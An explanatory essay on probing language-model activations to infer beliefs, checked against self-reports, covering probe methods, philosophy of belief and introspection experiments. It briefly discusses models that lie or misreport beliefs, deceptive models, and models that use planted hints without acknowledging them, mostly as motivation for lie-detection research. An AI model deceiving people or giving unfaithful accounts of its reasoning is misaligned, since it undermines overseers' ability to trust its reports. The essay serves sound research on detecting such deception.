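# Inferring a language model's beliefs from activations checked against its self-reports

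## What the inference is: activations, self-reports and unchecked cases

A large language model generates text one small piece at a time, computing many intermediate numbers, called activations, for each piece. Anyone who runs the model on their own machines can record them. Researchers train small classifiers, called probes, to tell from these activations whether the model takes a statement to be true. One way to check a probe is to compare its results with the model's self-reports, which are its answers when asked what it believes, knows or is confident in. If the two agree often enough, the probe may offer a way to infer the model's beliefs without asking it.

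Suppose a team asks a model a thousand yes-or-no factual questions and runs a probe on its activations. The probe agrees with the model's answer on 960 of them. The team then keeps the probe running while the model writes a long report on the history of a dam. When the model writes that engineers finished the dam in 1962, the probe's output drops from about 0.9 to 0.1. The team might infer that the model believes the date is wrong, but nobody has asked the model, so there is no self-report to check the inference against.

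The thousand questions are checked cases because the team had reports to compare with the probe's readings. The sentence about the dam is an unchecked case because no trusted report or other standard exists for it. The hard part is inferring from the results on the questions whether the probe is right about the dam.

### What a probe reads

Current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. The model splits its input into tokens (words or parts of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Each vector then goes through a series of computations called layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention copies information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a small network then processes each token's vector separately. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) uses the example prompt "New Orleans is in". By the last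 layer, the vector at "in" must hold whatever the model needs to rank "Louisiana" above "banana" as the next word.

The layers do not hand over a fresh vector each time. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe a residual stream: a running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds its result to. After layer ℓ the stream is simply a sum,

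h = (the token's original vector) + (output of layer 1) + … + (output of layer ℓ).

This vector may have hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. Layers pass information to one another through the stream, which does no computing itself, so it is a sensible place to look for anything one layer computes and a later layer might use.

A linear probe is about the simplest thing one can fit to such a vector:

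p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here h is the activation vector at one layer and one token. The vector w holds one weight for each entry of h, and w·h is the sum of each entry times its weight. The offset b is a single number. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns any number z into a value between 0 and 1, so p can serve as the probe's estimate of the probability that the statement is true. For example, if activations had only two entries, with w = (2, −1) and b = −0.5, an activation of (1, 0.5) would give w·h + b = 2 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1, and p would be about 0.73. An activation of (0.2, 0.9) would give −1, and p would be about 0.27. Geometrically, w is a direction in activation space, and the probe measures how far along that direction an activation lies.

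To find w and b, researchers feed the model statements with known labels, record the activations and adjust the probe until its outputs fit the labels, leaving the model unchanged. *DePass* (2025) uses a typical method. It takes the activation at the final token of each prompt (the only position that has received information from the whole prompt), fits one probe per layer, and tests on prompts held back from training. Across several Llama and Qwen models, accuracy rose with depth and often passed 90% in the middle-to-late layers. Because the fitting trains only the probe, a p of 0.8 is the probe's estimate of a label. Calling it the model's own degree of confidence would require a further argument.

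Accuracy depends on the cut-off, usually p = 0.5. Many papers therefore give the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. Suppose three true statements score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three false ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The true statement scores higher in eight of the nine true-false pairs (all except 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect ranking gives 1 and a perfectly reversed ranking gives 0.

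*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) used this number to select facts for experiments that train a model to contradict what it already holds. Before that training, the researchers computed a truth probe's AUROC for each candidate fact over pairs of statements. They kept facts at 0.75 and above and dropped those at 0.4 and below, with no candidate falling in between. All the dropped facts were events from after the end of the model's training data. *Knowingly Wrong* interprets values near 0 as meaning that the model holds the false version "or has no view". But if the model had no view, the AUROC should be around 0.5, given more than a handful of pairs. A value near 0 means that the probe regularly ranks the false version above the true one, perhaps because the model expected events to go the other way. The difference doesn't affect the screening, since both sorts of fact get dropped, but it would matter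 to anyone who wanted to know what the model believes about them.

### The argument

Call any measurement on activations an indicator if someone reads it as a sign of what the model believes. A probe is one example. The inference then goes like this:

1. In checked cases, the indicator agrees with the model's self-reports.
2. Those self-reports express what the model believes.
3. The indicator bears the same relation to belief in unchecked cases as it does in checked ones.
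4. So, in unchecked cases, the indicator is evidence of what the model believes.

A team can establish premise 1 by counting how often the probe agrees with the model's answers, but the count can make the probe look better than it is. If the model answered 950 of the thousand questions correctly, an indicator that tracked something else, such as whether most textbooks would back the statement, could agree with the model on all 950 without being sensitive to this model's beliefs in particular. The 50 questions the model got wrong are the informative ones, because they show whether the probe agrees with the model's answers or with the facts.

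Researchers sometimes discard questions on which a model's self-report differs from the accepted truth. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) defines a model's "default belief" as the stance that its ordinary helpful-assistant persona consistently takes when it has no incentive to lie. The researchers sampled five answers to each question to establish this belief, then dropped any question on which the assistant was wrong. They wanted to test whether probes can recover knowledge that a model contradicts while playing a character, so they needed questions on which the model demonstrably had that knowledge. But on the remaining questions, the model's default answer is always the true one, so the test cannot distinguish a probe that tracks what the model says by default from one that tracks the truth.

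Premise 2, that the reports express beliefs, is false if the model gives its answers for some other reason, such as playing a part or having been rewarded in training for answers that users like. Philosophers also disagree about what would make an internal state a belief. Premise 3, that the relation carries over, is false if the probe detects a property that accompanies belief in quiz questions but not elsewhere. A number of probes have failed in this way on new data.

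*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) illustrates what premise 3 requires in practice. The researchers trained a truth probe on plain factual statements, fed in as raw text, and then read it while models played characters in a chat format. Because the change of format alone could have affected the probe, they tested it on held-out factual statements in the chat format. It did nearly as well there, with only the offset shifted. AUROC does not detect a uniform shift like this, because it depends only on how the scores are ranked. If every score in the toy example above fell by the same amount, the ranking would stay the same, but true statements could fall below the 0.5 cut-off. The researchers therefore compare scores with one another and do not rely on their absolute values. Their check does not rule out another problem they raise, which is that the probe may track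 how coherent or likely a statement is. This matters for characters from another era, whose beliefs are often false but sound plausible.

Suppose that in checked cases the probe reads "true" for 95% of the statements the model believes and 5% of those it does not, a ratio of 19 to 1. If a statement had even odds of being believed beforehand, a reading of "true" makes belief 95% likely. If the figures during report-writing are instead 60% and 40%, the ratio falls to 1.5 and the same reading makes belief only 60% likely. Premise 3 is the claim that "the same relation" holds during report-writing, which here means that the first pair of figures still applies. Unchecked cases by definition have no self-reports from which to estimate the second pair.

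Researchers can also do the reverse and check self-reports against internal measures. Ethan Perez and Robert Long proposed this in 2023 with the welfare of AI systems in mind, according to *Don't Ask* (2026), which examines what a model's numerical ratings of itself measure. Either direction is reasonable on its own, but a team that fits a probe to a set of reports cannot then cite the probe as confirmation that those reports were sincere.

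### Three kinds of unchecked case

The dam report is a case where nobody asked the model about its processing. Stopping the model to ask would change its input, and the answer would come from a new computation. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, where a model moves through a small grid world of walls, a key and a locked door. They estimated the model's beliefs about its situation both from activations and by asking it. Because the answers came from separate runs through the network, they analysed the answers separately and left them out of their main measure of whether the model's actions fit its beliefs.

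*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) introduces the Jacobian lens, a tool that lists the words an activation tends to make a model say, now or later. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 read suspicious search results, the list showed, without anyone asking the model, that it was treating them as an attempt to plant instructions. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, points to entries such as "fake" and "fraud" that need not appear in the model's output.

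The same commentary cites a worry the philosopher Ned Block raised about research on human consciousness. Scientists who accept only what subjects can report as their standard will tend to find the brain mechanisms behind reporting, and may miss experiences that are never reported. The worry also applies to probes. A probe selected for its agreement with a model's self-reports may be very good at finding states that lead to reports, but nobody will have tested it on states that don't.

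**Dormant information.** *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) separates occurrent attitudes, which are active at a given moment, from dispositional ones, which are usually inactive but can become active. Chalmers's belief that Paris is the capital of France is dispositional while he sleeps. He suggests that in a neural network, activations encode occurrent attitudes and weights (the numbers fixed by training) encode dispositional ones. A probe reads only activations, so to learn about a dormant belief, a researcher has to present the statement to the model and read the activations that result, as the screening in *Knowingly Wrong* does. This shows how the model responds to the statement. Finding out whether the model already held a belief or formed a judgement on the spot takes more work.

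**Conflict between activations and report.** Sometimes the indicator contradicts the model's report, as when the model reports that a statement is false and the probe scores it as true. The inference is then harder to justify, because premise 2 relied on the model's reports and the researcher now wants to overrule one of them. Overruling it can be legitimate if there is an independent reason to trust the earlier reports and not this one. The "no incentive to lie" clause in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* is an attempt to supply such a reason.

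A model's self-report can conflict with its activations without the model lying. *Not One Belief* (2026), a study of how a model's internal signals change over a conversation, cites work by Miao and Ungar, who fitted one direction in activation space to whether an answer is accurate and found another underlying the confidence the model states. The two directions were nearly at right angles, so an activation can move far along one while its score on the other hardly changes. If the model says it is 90% sure and a probe using the accuracy direction gives 40%, both numbers have a basis in the activations, and it isn't obvious that either is what the model really thinks.

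### Why people want the inference

The most direct reason to infer a model's beliefs from its activations is to catch it saying something it knows is false. Calling a false statement a lie requires knowing what the speaker believed, and *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that this is hard even when building a test set for lie detectors. Context easily changes what a model seems to believe, and a model may treat the description of a situation as a cue to role-play.

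Another motive is auditing. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that interviews job candidates, recommends some of them and explains why. Its explanation might be impeccable even if the recommendation depended on race or gender, and nobody could tell without some view of the internal reasons. They also explain why the usual ways of eliciting people's honest beliefs don't help much with models. An economist can offer someone a bet, or pay them by a scoring rule under which they earn most by stating their true probability. A model cannot receive the money, and it is unclear that it would care. They added in 2024 that a model's behaviour is too limited to reveal much. That argument is weaker now that models act as agents and researchers such as Okcu and colleagues can infer preferences from the moves they choose. Herrmann and Levinstein are still right that with a model, unlike a person,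 one can see every internal number and change any of them.

People may also simply be curious about what a model takes to be true. The most ambitious version of this is Chalmers's idea of thought logging, in which a system records all of an AI's relevant propositional attitudes over time. These are stances towards a claim, such as belief, desire or degree of confidence. His sample log for a chess program contains a goal (to win this game), a judgement held with confidence 0.8 (that a certain queen move will win), a second goal (to make that move) and the action itself. The type of attitude matters as much as the content. A system that believes a war has broken out is in a very different state from one that has a war as its goal, but a list of active concepts would show "war" for both.

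A complete log of a system's attitudes is probably impossible, because anyone who believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q, and the list would never end. Chalmers suggests logging only occurrent attitudes or letting users query the log. Even in a shorter log, almost all entries would be unchecked, since nobody can stop a working system at every step to ask whether the latest entry is right.

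Chalmers does not think current probes are adequate for this task. The standard method needs a separate probe for each proposition, so it cannot find a belief that no one thought to look for. Training a probe also requires knowing whether the proposition is true, which is easy for the squares of a game board but much harder for most of what people want to ask about. Probes also suit belief-like states, and it isn't obvious how to extend them to goals. He expects the project to take decades.

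## What makes an internal state a belief

Whether a probe detects a model's beliefs depends on what counts as a belief in a language model. Suppose a model is reading a novel in which the moon is made of cheese. A researcher fits a probe to its activations that accurately separates "the moon is made of cheese" from claims the novel contradicts. The probe has detected something in the activations, but it would be odd to conclude that the model now believes the moon is made of cheese. There are at least four things the probe could have detected.

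### Decoding, using, representing and believing

On the weakest definition, a belief is information that a suitable classifier can recover from the model's activations. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) illustrates how weak this condition may be with Othello-GPT, a transformer trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello without being given the rules or a picture of the board. Probes on its activations classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%. The network might keep track of the board, but a sufficiently complex probe could also recover the list of moves from the activations, learn the rules during its own training and work out the board itself, even if the network never did. A linear probe can only take a weighted sum of the activations, so it can do little of this computation itself, though it may still find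 information that the model doesn't use.

To find out whether the model uses the information, researchers change the activation and watch the output. When they edited Othello-GPT's activations to change the colour of a square, its predicted moves changed to fit the edited board. In the novel with the cheese moon, a comparable edit might remove the cheese, and the model's draft of the next chapter would no longer have the astronauts packing crackers. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, treat carrying information and guiding behaviour as separate conditions on representation. Any model that continues the novel well will probably meet both conditions for the cheese moon, so meeting them can't be enough for belief.

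Representing a proposition takes more than having the right concepts active. "Moon" and "cheese" might both be active because a passage describes an astronaut eating a cheese sandwich. Chalmers gives the more worrying example of "kill humans" and "don't kill humans", which a list of active concepts might not distinguish. He describes work by Feng and colleagues that gets closer to propositions. Their probes first identify names and countries in a passage, then detect which name the model has bound to which country, and return entries such as LivesIn(Greg, Italy). A similar probe run on a novel in which the moon is made of cheese might return MadeOf(moon, cheese).

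Millière and Buckner add that a genuine representation must be able to be wrong. Suppose a model writes a plural verb after a singular subject, and a probe shows that the activation encoded "plural". If shifting the activation to "singular" corrects the verb, that is some evidence that the model had misrepresented the subject. But this inference requires already having a theory of what the activation is supposed to be about. That isn't obvious in the cheese moon example, where MadeOf(moon, cheese) is correct if the activation is about the novel but mistaken if it is about the actual moon.

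Belief also requires a particular attitude toward a proposition. Chalmers distinguishes believing a proposition from supposing it, as people do when they work out what would follow if it rained. Readers of fiction do something similar. The natural way to tell the two apart is to check whether the model still relies on the proposition outside the story. If a novel says the moon is made of cheese, but the model still designs for rock and dust when asked to plan a lunar landing, it took the claim to be true only in the novel.

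It can be hard to tell whether a model believes something or is only pretending, though. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda instructed Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and then found it very hard to persuade it otherwise. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect, so they concluded that the plain instruction had changed what the model believed about itself. That is a reasonable reading, but the difference could also arise because "pretend" implies that the model may stop.

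### Two accounts of belief

Philosophers disagree about what makes a represented proposition a belief, and some deny that beliefs require representations.

Goldstein and Levinstein associate the representational account of belief with Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske. On this account, believing that p means having an internal state that represents p and plays the right causal role in the system. For a belief about the moon, that role would include influencing answers, plans and further inferences whenever the moon is relevant. If the account is correct, researchers who use a probe are right to look for an internal state, but the state they find may not represent p or may not play the right causal role.

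The interpretive account, whose best-known defenders are Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, starts from behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein quote Robert Stalnaker's version, on which to believe that p is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if p (along with one's other beliefs) were true. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda adopt a pragmatic form, on which a system has a belief to the extent that treating it as a rational agent with that belief lets people predict what it does. On this view, an activation is at most evidence of how the model would behave. They allow that an explicit internal representation of p might be sufficient for believing p, but they do not think it is necessary.

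The two accounts differ over Ned Block's lookup-table machine, which holds a conversation by finding each input in a table and printing the reply listed there. The table contains a sensible reply to every possible input. Someone who goes strictly by behaviour seems bound to say the machine has beliefs, because attributing beliefs to it is a very good way to predict its replies. On the representational account it has none, since nothing in it stands for the moon and steers all its replies about the moon. Block offered the machine as a counterexample to the Turing test, a test of intelligence based on conversation alone.

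Smith and colleagues consider a machine that looks up its replies in a table. An observer might reasonably classify some of the replies as lies, but the stored entries would presumably contain no pattern that a classifier could learn from some lies and use to detect others. No real model works like this. Smith and colleagues note that a table of GPT-3's outputs for every input would need far more bits than there are atoms in the observable universe, and Millière and Buckner point out that language models produce text that is not in their training data.

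A chess program that searches through possible moves is a more realistic case. It may often play discovered attacks, in which one piece moves aside to open a line for another, and expecting them would help an opponent. Yet the program need not represent the concept "discovered attack", because the search can find each one separately. Similarly, a language model might act across many tasks as though the moon were made of rock, without any single state being responsible. On the interpretive account, the model would have this belief, but a probe would miss it. A failed search for a belief in the activations is therefore weaker evidence that the model lacks it on the interpretive account than on the representational one.

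Smith and colleagues also give an example in which behaviour fits several beliefs equally well. A man arrives at the office without his keycard and says he left it at home. Everything he says and does fits many beliefs about where it is, for example on the bed, in the bedroom, in a coat pocket or on some flat surface, and there may be no further fact about which one he holds. For a model in his position, one probe might score "on the bed" at 0.6 and another might score "in a coat pocket" at 0.3, but on the interpretive account there may be no fact that precise about where the model believes the keycard is.

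Representationalism may not settle what a model believes, because the content of an internal state can also be indeterminate. Millière and Buckner describe a neural state in a frog that is usually triggered by flies and sometimes by bees. If the state represents whatever triggers it, its content is "fly or bee" and it is never wrong. The usual remedy is to ask what evolution or learning selected the state to do. A language model's initial training rewards predicting text, so a state might have been selected to track what a text like this would assert rather than what is true. Millière and Buckner cite an argument by Mollo and Millière that later training on human preferences can give states the function of tracking the world. If that argument is wrong, even a "truth" probe with perfect accuracy might be detecting something about texts.

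### Herrmann and Levinstein's four standards

Herrmann and Levinstein turn these ideas into four standards for a representation that researchers can decode: accuracy, coherence, use and uniformity. Their search for an internal state puts them nearer the representational side, but they also choose standards that make the state useful to people studying the model. Meeting each standard is a matter of degree, and the better a state meets them, the more sense it makes to call it belief-like.

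**Accuracy** means that the decoded beliefs are mostly true on questions where researchers know the answer and have good reason to expect the model to know it. If the decoder gives probabilities, they should do well on a proper scoring rule. The Brier score is one. It charges (1 − p)² when a statement is true and p² when it is false, so someone whose real probability is q expects to pay

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q),

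which is smallest when p = q.

The standard requires accuracy because beliefs are meant to help explain why the model performs well, and true beliefs do that. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only that beliefs be reasonable given what the model has read, but found that much harder to test. They compare their choice to Davidson's principle of charity, in which interpreters begin by assuming that a speaker is mostly right about obvious things, such as whether there are chairs in the room.

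Test questions must have settled answers, so the test set cannot include claims like "Humans have free will" or "Keynesian economics is broadly correct", even though people would like to ask about them. On settled questions, a probe that tracks what scientists accept, what textbooks support, or what is true and easy to verify online could score as well as a probe that tracks truth. Grammar can also cause problems. Herrmann and Levinstein found that probes chosen for accuracy alone failed on sentences containing "not".

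**Coherence** means that the decoded beliefs fit together. Degrees of belief should roughly obey the laws of probability, and rewording a sentence should not change the result. For example, "the cup is to the right of the dog" should score the same as "the dog is to the left of the cup". A method that works on "Paris is in France" and "Proust was a French author" should also work on logical combinations of them, such as the two joined by "and". Without some coherence, it is hard to say what the model believes at all. Coherence can also be checked without knowing the answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but the probabilities of the two should still add up to 1.

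However, coherence is too easy to satisfy. For any complete and consistent world w, we can set p(A) = 1 if A is true in w and 0 if it is not. This p obeys the laws of probability, including p(A) + p(not A) = 1. If the cheese-moon novel were filled out into such a world, a probe for "true in the novel" would therefore be coherent. Herrmann and Levinstein list "true at world w" among the structures that pass the test without being belief. Requiring accuracy as well rules out the cheese world, because the moon's composition is a settled question, but it doesn't rule out a world that matches the actual one on every test question and differs on string theory.

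**Use** requires the model to rely on the representation, as a believer would, when it works out what to write. For example, suppose a model is asked whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple outside in the rain. Researchers push its activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards representing the claim as false. If the model now recommends the newspaper, that suggests it was using the representation as a belief.

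Testing whether a model uses an internal state in the right way is harder for belief than for grammar. Changing the representation of "people" from plural to singular should predictably make "is" more likely than "are" as the next word. Changing a belief has no such fixed effect, because what a system does with a belief depends on its goals. True beliefs would help both an honest model and a deceptive one, but the two would say very different things. Use is still a better test than accuracy or coherence of whether a model believes something or the information can merely be decoded from its activations. The state must also be used as a belief. If a model is writing a novel that includes a claim about the moon, a state that only shapes the next chapter is not a belief about the moon, even though the model uses it.

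**Uniformity** requires that the same representation, read by the same method, work across subjects, such as the locations of cities, the sizes of numbers and the qualities of a job candidate. If "true" lay in one direction for cities and in the opposite direction for numbers, the representation would fail this requirement even if a separate probe for each subject were perfect. Herrmann and Levinstein want uniformity because it would let researchers decode beliefs on subjects where they do not know the answers. Without it, an indicator could be accurate, coherent and used by the model on every question the researchers tested, and they would still have no reason to trust it on other questions.

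They present uniformity as a pragmatic requirement. A model that tracked truth differently for different subjects would in some sense have beliefs, but no single representation of them. A method that works on the cases checked can therefore fail on unchecked ones even when the model has beliefs. They also report some weak evidence against uniformity from Marks and Tegmark, who found that the direction separating true from false could differ even between closely related kinds of statement. Better methods might help. Marks and Tegmark's probes worked better at later layers as sentences combined more claims, and a method that selected the right layer for each sentence could count as uniform even though the location changed.

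Better probes won't remove two difficulties with the uniformity standard. First, researchers can test uniformity only on subjects where they have something to check against, so extending it to other subjects is always an induction. Second, the standard concerns changes of subject, but unchecked cases often differ in what the model is doing. For example, an astronomy quiz and a novel can both be about the moon. A probe that works on quiz questions about cities, numbers and plants could still confuse what a story asserts with what the model takes to be true.

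### Which kind of belief an activation could show

Chalmers, like Goldstein and Levinstein, locates a network's occurrent beliefs in its activations and its dispositional beliefs in its weights. On this view, a single activation can show at most an occurrent belief, which Chalmers thinks may be better called a "judgement".

A dispositional belief concerns what would happen across many situations, so one reading of a model's activations is weak evidence for it, just as one polite reply is weak evidence that a person is polite. Readings from twenty differently worded questions and several tasks would be much stronger evidence. If the result changes with the prompt, Chalmers would compare the model to people who lack a definite belief but may have something like one in a given context, which the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel calls in-between belief.

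Editing a language model's weights can show how patchy a stored "belief" is. Chalmers describes an experiment in which Meng and colleagues altered a middle layer of a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, as one would expect if it believed the tower was there. But when given the opening "Rome has a tower called", it did not continue with the Eiffel Tower.

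Goldstein and Levinstein think this kind of instability, where small changes in wording produce very different behaviour, is potentially the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs. It matters on both accounts, since a state that doesn't reliably guide behaviour isn't playing the role of a belief either. They sketch two replies. Each conversation might produce a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires, or the model might have a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, in which case its varying answers would show a gap between what it says and what it believes.

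Both replies raise problems for using probes. If every conversation is a new agent, a team that checks a probe in one conversation and reads it in another has checked it on a different agent. If the answers vary because the model adjusts them to please people, its self-reports are a poor standard for checking the probe.

Another argument against models having beliefs is that they cannot revise them. Grace Helton holds that a real belief must be able to change in response to strong evidence against it, and a model's weights are normally fixed after training. Goldstein and Levinstein answer that models learn from what is in the prompt, so their occurrent states can respond to evidence even though their stored ones can't. On this view, a model could have occurrent beliefs but no dispositional ones. That would be convenient for researchers who read activations, but it brings back the problem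 of the novel, which is also in the prompt. A probe would have to distinguish prompts that give the model evidence from prompts that only ask it to imagine something.

### Whether there is one right set of beliefs to find

The keycard example leaves open only which of several similar beliefs a person has. A 2026 conference abstract, *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, raises the more radical possibility that incompatible sets of attitudes could fit an agent equally well. The argument goes back to W. V. Quine and Davidson. If an agent's attitudes are whatever best makes sense of it as a rational being, and several sets make equally good sense of it, then nothing makes one set the real one. A thought log like the one Chalmers proposes would then depend on the interpreter's choices as much as on the system.

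Different combinations of beliefs and goals can produce the same behavior. Suppose a coding agent runs a slow test only when the probability of a bug, multiplied by how bad it would be to miss one, is greater than how bad it would be to wait for the test. An agent that puts the probability at 0.1 and the badness of a missed bug at 50 gets a product of 5. So does an agent that puts them at 0.5 and 10. Both will run the test in exactly the same circumstances, though one thinks a bug is unlikely and the other thinks it is as likely as not. Other choices might distinguish them, such as whether to warn the user that a bug is probable. The objection is that more than one combination may still fit all the agent's choices. Smith and colleagues think this is especially a problem for language models. We can assume that an animal wants food or safety and infer its beliefs from what it does, but a model's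 beliefs and goals are both uncertain.

Chalmers's framework partly answers this by using more evidence. He contrasts Davidson's project, which allowed the interpreter only behaviour, with David Lewis's, which allowed all the physical facts about the person. For an AI system, researchers can use its weights, activations, inputs and training history. Chalmers grants that theories based only on how a system uses its states often leave a lot indeterminate. Theories based only on what information the states carry do badly with abstract concepts such as democracy, and he notes that philosophers increasingly merge the two approaches. In the coding example, an activation that tracked how often bugs occur, but not how much harm they cause, would favour one combination over the other. The abstract already allows some of this evidence, since it includes the agent's "internal organisation" among the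 things an interpretation has to fit. It concludes only that we must either give up the interpretive account or find stricter constraints.

Chalmers is also willing to speak of generalised attitudes instead of beliefs in the everyday sense. A system can have these without having a mind, and he expects researchers to refine the categories as they go. A thermostat, for example, represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has a target of 70, whether or not it has beliefs. This avoids the dispute about minds but does little to resolve underdetermination, because rival sets of generalised attitudes could also fit the same system.

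Goldstein and Levinstein think the evidence that language models represent the world is strong, but they leave open whether models have beliefs and desires. They reject the argument that a system trained to predict words can do nothing else, since representing the world may be a good way to predict words. Coding agents that break a task into parts, run tests and change their plans when something fails are easy to describe as having beliefs and desires, and their long sequences of actions give an interpreter more evidence. But the goals come from the user's prompt, each session typically starts afresh, and the behaviour may reflect a patchwork of influences from training and instructions. They expect the question to become easier to answer on the representational account as researchers learn what the internal states do.

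Underdetermination would be a bigger problem for a complete log than for a single well-chosen question. Two interpretations of a model might differ on its goals and exactly how confident it is, but both include the belief that the moon is rock. If every interpretation that fits the evidence includes that belief, a researcher can attribute it to the model without knowing which interpretation is right. For the coding agent, however, the choice of interpretation changes the estimated probability of a bug from 0.1 to 0.5. The agent's decisions about the test fit both estimates equally well, so a probe that returned 0.5 would need other evidence to support it.

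## How far self-reports can serve as the standard

To find out whether the coding agent puts the probability of a bug at 0.1 or 0.5, a researcher could ask it. The answer is useful only if premise 2 holds, so that the model's self-reports express what it believes. What the researcher asks also matters, because researchers use several different things as labels for "what the model believes".

### Four labels for one belief

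Suppose the agent has just written a sorting function. A researcher could label the case by whether the function has a bug, by the agent's answer to a neutral question ("Does this function contain a bug?"), by the probability of a bug that the agent states, or by its account of what was going on as it wrote the code ("I was unsure about the last loop"). These labels can all differ. The function might have a bug that the agent denies, while the agent puts the chance of one at 30% and claims it never had any doubts.

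Truth is the only one of these labels that doesn't depend on the model's self-reports, but it can validate a belief indicator only where the model knows the answer. If the agent wrongly believes its code works, a perfect belief probe will score "there is a bug" as false, and the researcher will count this as an error.

The neutral answer avoids this problem because it changes when the model is mistaken. But it doesn't distinguish what the model believes from what it is disposed to say. If training rewarded the agent for sounding sure of its code, it may deny bugs that it would look for if asked to test the function.

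A self-report can include **stated confidence**, which is how likely the model says a claim is to be true. Researchers can check these numbers against outcomes. About 30% of the functions that the agent gives a 30% chance of having a bug should have one. Passing that test shows that the numbers are well calibrated, but not that they come from the state that guides the agent's decisions. *Don't Ask* reviews mixed evidence on whether they do. Models' stated confidence tends to cluster in a narrow high range and agrees only weakly to moderately with the probabilities they give their own answers. But Kumaran and colleagues found that models compute stated confidence from a representation that forms while they write the answer and persists until someone asks for it. Zhang and colleagues found that requesting confidence alongside a multiple-choice question barely changed the answer probabilities.

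**A description of an inner state** is the hardest to check, since nothing in the code shows whether the agent was unsure about the last loop. There is also reason to doubt such descriptions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that when researchers planted hints about the answer in a prompt, the models used the hints but acknowledged them in only a minority of their written reasoning.

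A model may not need to look inward to report a belief about the world. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) mentions the philosopher Alex Byrne's account, on which people answer "do I believe p?" by considering whether p is true. If models do the same, then for neutral questions premise 2 requires only sincerity, meaning that the model answers from whatever it would otherwise rely on. For descriptions of inner states, premise 2 requires introspection, which is a much bigger assumption.

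### Why agreement can pick the wrong indicator

Even fairly good reports can mislead a team that is choosing between probes. Suppose a model's reports misstate its beliefs on 100 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions. A probe that tracks belief perfectly will match the reports on 900 questions, while one that tracks only what the model is about to say will match them on all 1,000. If the team chooses by agreement with the reports, it will keep the second probe, even though that probe is wrong about the model's beliefs on 100 questions.

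The probe in the dam example agreed with the model on 960 of 1,000 questions. If 100 of the model's reports were misreports, at most 900 of those agreements were with accurate reports, so the probe repeated at least 60 misreports. It is therefore right about the model's beliefs on at most 940 questions, and on at most 40 of the 100 misreports, where a probe would be most useful. Agreement above 90% is a bad sign here because it means the probe repeats some misreports, but the team usually won't recognise this because it doesn't know how often the model misreports.

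A partial remedy is to include questions on which the model's answer should differ from its belief, for instance by ordering it to answer "yes" to everything. A probe that only tracks the next word would then output "true" for every question. This won't expose a probe that shares errors that training built into the model's ordinary answers.

### Do reports draw on internal states?

Some of the evidence comes from behaviour alone. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict properties of its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, such as whether its output would be even or odd. Its predictions were more accurate than those of a second model trained on records of the first model's behaviour, which suggests that the first model had information missing from the records. It might have worked out what it would say and then identified the property from that. However,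 the skill was narrow, and models trained this way did not do better on related tasks.

In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025), Song, Hu and Mahowald compared 21 open models' judgements about whether sentences were grammatical with the probabilities each model assigned to those sentences. If a model's judgements drew on its own knowledge, they should fit its own probabilities better than another model's, but according to *Agentic Large Language Models*, they did not.

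Singh and colleagues re-examined a study that bears more directly on belief. In that study, Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues gave models prompts that contradicted a stored fact, for example by claiming that the capital of France is Rome. They measured from the activations whether the stored answer or the prompt's answer dominated, sorted the results into three classes, and showed the model examples so that it could predict its own class. The models were right 42% to 54% of the time. Singh and colleagues then trained simple classifiers on only the starting vectors for the two names ("France" and "Rome"), before any layer had processed them. The classifiers were right 50% to 57% of the time. The models may have consulted their internal states, but their success doesn't show that they did, because the names alone were enough to reach similar accuracy.

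### Injected concepts

Testing a model's descriptions of its inner states is easier when those states are known independently. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) achieved this by inserting the state himself. To get a vector for a concept, he recorded Claude's activations after the prompt "Tell me about" followed by a word, then subtracted the average over other words. He explained to the model that a researcher could inject thoughts into its network, added the vector to the residual stream, and asked whether it detected a thought and what the thought was about.

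A trial counted as a success only if the model gave a coherent answer, claimed to detect something before using the word for the injected concept, and named the right concept. The order matters because injecting "bread" makes a model more likely to talk about bread, and it could then work out from its own words what had been injected. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models in the experiment, succeeded in about 20% of trials at the most effective layer and strength. None of the production models claimed to detect an injected thought in 100 trials without an injection. The injections also didn't make Opus 4.1 more likely to say "yes" to unrelated questions whose answer was no, so a general bias towards "yes" doesn't explain the result.

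The reports are therefore much more informative when they are positive. Suppose half the trials contain an injection, and count every failed detection as a denial. A positive report makes an injection almost certain, but a denial only lowers its probability from 50% to 0.4/0.9, or about 44%. Sometimes the injection shows up in the denial. With "ocean" injected, the model denied detecting a thought and then remarked that the ocean remained calm.

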